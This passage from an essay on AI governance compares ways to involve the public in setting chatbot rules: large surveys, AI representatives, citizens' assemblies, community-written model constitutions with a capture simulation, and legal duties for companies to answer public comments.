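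Chatbot users also lack the local knowledge that helped farmers. Members of a farmers' group in Rakai could see who was absent, and farmers in Kiteto could compare their maize with a demonstration plot. A chatbot user can't see who was left out of a consultation or what answers other people get. However, people who rank answers alone at home have no chairman to defer to, so they should be less likely to keep quiet because someone outranks them, as happened in some village meetings.

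Finally, a farmer who acts on a bad forecast mostly harms her own household, while a chatbot that obeys its user can harm strangers. AI companies therefore have better reasons than weather offices to refuse popular requests. It will also be harder to tell whether they refused for safety or convenience.

### Larger surveys and AI representatives

Surveys can reach far more people than meetings can. Anthropic (2026) reported a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 520 members in a sample that size, compared with ten in a sample of 1,000. Small groups are easy to overlook, so this difference is a strong argument for large surveys.

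But a larger sample does not remove an entry filter. With 52,000 responses, the estimate in the example about offering a human being would be 40%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, and it would still be 15 points too low. Surveys also tend to be shallow. Anthropic found that 64% of Americans feared job losses from AI, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help a manager plan layoffs.

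Anthis and colleagues propose AI representatives as a way to combine scale with discussion. A person could give one short interview and have a representative take part in many debates, including ones that are technical or involve confidential information. Most participants thought their representative had described their views accurately.

The same study also supports critics of AI representatives. Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, and 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation. One felt that their representative had been "steamrolled". Absent people also have less chance to change their minds. Participants shifted an average of 15.4% of their own budgets after joining a discussion, compared with 13.9% after a representative spoke for them. The difference is small, but it would probably matter more in a long debate with new evidence. For now, AI representatives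 seem better suited to additional discussions that people could not attend than to replacing discussions they could attend themselves.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly selected group time to learn about an issue before making recommendations. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Each resident spent about 25 hours on the assembly, over 1,000 hours in total, which is enough time to hear about risks that people can't see in a single chatbot conversation.

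Some advocates want assemblies with a much wider remit. Landemore (2026) proposes one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Independence would be an advantage because AI companies would no longer choose the questions.

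The main objection is that 40 people are too few to reliably include members of small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, there is about a 13% chance that 40 people drawn at random will include none of its members. For a group that makes up 2%, the chance is about 45%. Organizers can reserve places for groups they know about, but not for those they have overlooked. Requiring people to give up three weekends also excludes more of them than a survey does, unless the organizers pay participants and provide childcare.

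Independence also has a drawback. Snohomish County invited residents to help shape its own policy, so the county was waiting for their recommendations. An assembly independent of the companies would need a law or an agreement before any company had to act on its conclusions.

### Models for particular communities

People who disagree could also have different AI models. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that countries with their own models, such as Denmark, should write constitutions for those models and keep revising them with citizens' help. It argues that a country without such a constitution is likely to end up with the values of foreign companies.

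The proposed constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision is contested if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from an identifiable group and concerns values rather than facts. Suppose Danes still disagreed along religious lines about whether a chatbot should argue for assisted dying when a user asks it to. The constitution would include both the majority's rule and the minority's, with equal standing. Developers could then have the model present both positions, treat the majority's as a default that some services can change, or refer the user to a person.

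This preserves disagreements that Anthropic's consensus score would have removed. It also lets outsiders check whether the same group loses every time. But objectors scattered across many groups might not qualify, much as they could go unnoticed in Anthropic's experiment. A national model also still has one default for millions of people.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process to see whether hostile citizens could take it over. A 50-seat committee, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens, decided on proposals from 1,000 citizens. The process reliably withstood hostile citizens' proposals for harmful rules until those citizens made up more than 55% of the population.

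That result was almost inevitable because the simulation assumed that all developers act in good faith. When at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, typically none of the adopted rules were harmful if developers held 75% of the seats, and all were harmful if developers held 25%. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that more developer seats mean less power for citizens. A critic who distrusts the company would assume the opposite about developers and get the opposite advice.

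The simulation is more informative about workload. Citizens made 20 proposals per round, which was all the committee could handle, so every claim that a rule was contested added to the backlog. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds. More participation requires either more people to read what participants send in or software to summarize it, and those summaries would then influence decisions.

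### A duty to respond

None of these methods obliges a company to do anything with the results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that American government agencies, by contrast, must publish proposed rules, accept comments and respond to significant objections before issuing a final version. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that AI governance frameworks rarely provide a way to bind community input to changes in a system, and proposes a "participation ledger". If OpenAI had a duty to respond, it would have to give its reasons to the participants who wanted more tailored political content, and they could challenge its evidence.

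In Oakland, California, the city council cannot approve new surveillance technology until it has considered a privacy commission's recommendation and determined that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the arrangement's partial success to four conditions: the power to refuse existed before any consultation, the commission was independent of the police, the agency bore the burden of proof, and the agency had to report every year. They found no case in which good consultation methods alone had made a public agency accountable for an AI system.

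But the commission's nine members were volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. In Detroit, a similar law let the police decide what counted as an emergency that exempted them from the usual approval. Pandey and Saxena also argue that legal duties share the weakness of voluntary consultation, because officials can verify only the kinds of participation they know how to record.

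Critics of binding duties have other good arguments. A company has to be able to reject a popular but dangerous request quickly. Organizations with lawyers write more persuasive comments than ordinary users do, so a duty to answer the strongest objections could favor them. Opponents could also overwhelm the reviewers with paperwork. When hostile citizens in the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the committee recognized fewer than half of the genuine claims. A company might also stop consulting the public if every consultation created such a duty.

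Requiring the company to respond to public comments, but not to agree with them, would avoid the worst of these problems. The company could answer similar comments together, and it could reject dangerous requests immediately and explain why afterward. It could still give weak reasons, and an outside body would need the staff and legal power to challenge them. But outsiders would have a list of requests, decisions and reasons, and could use it to check whether the company mostly adopted what it had already planned.
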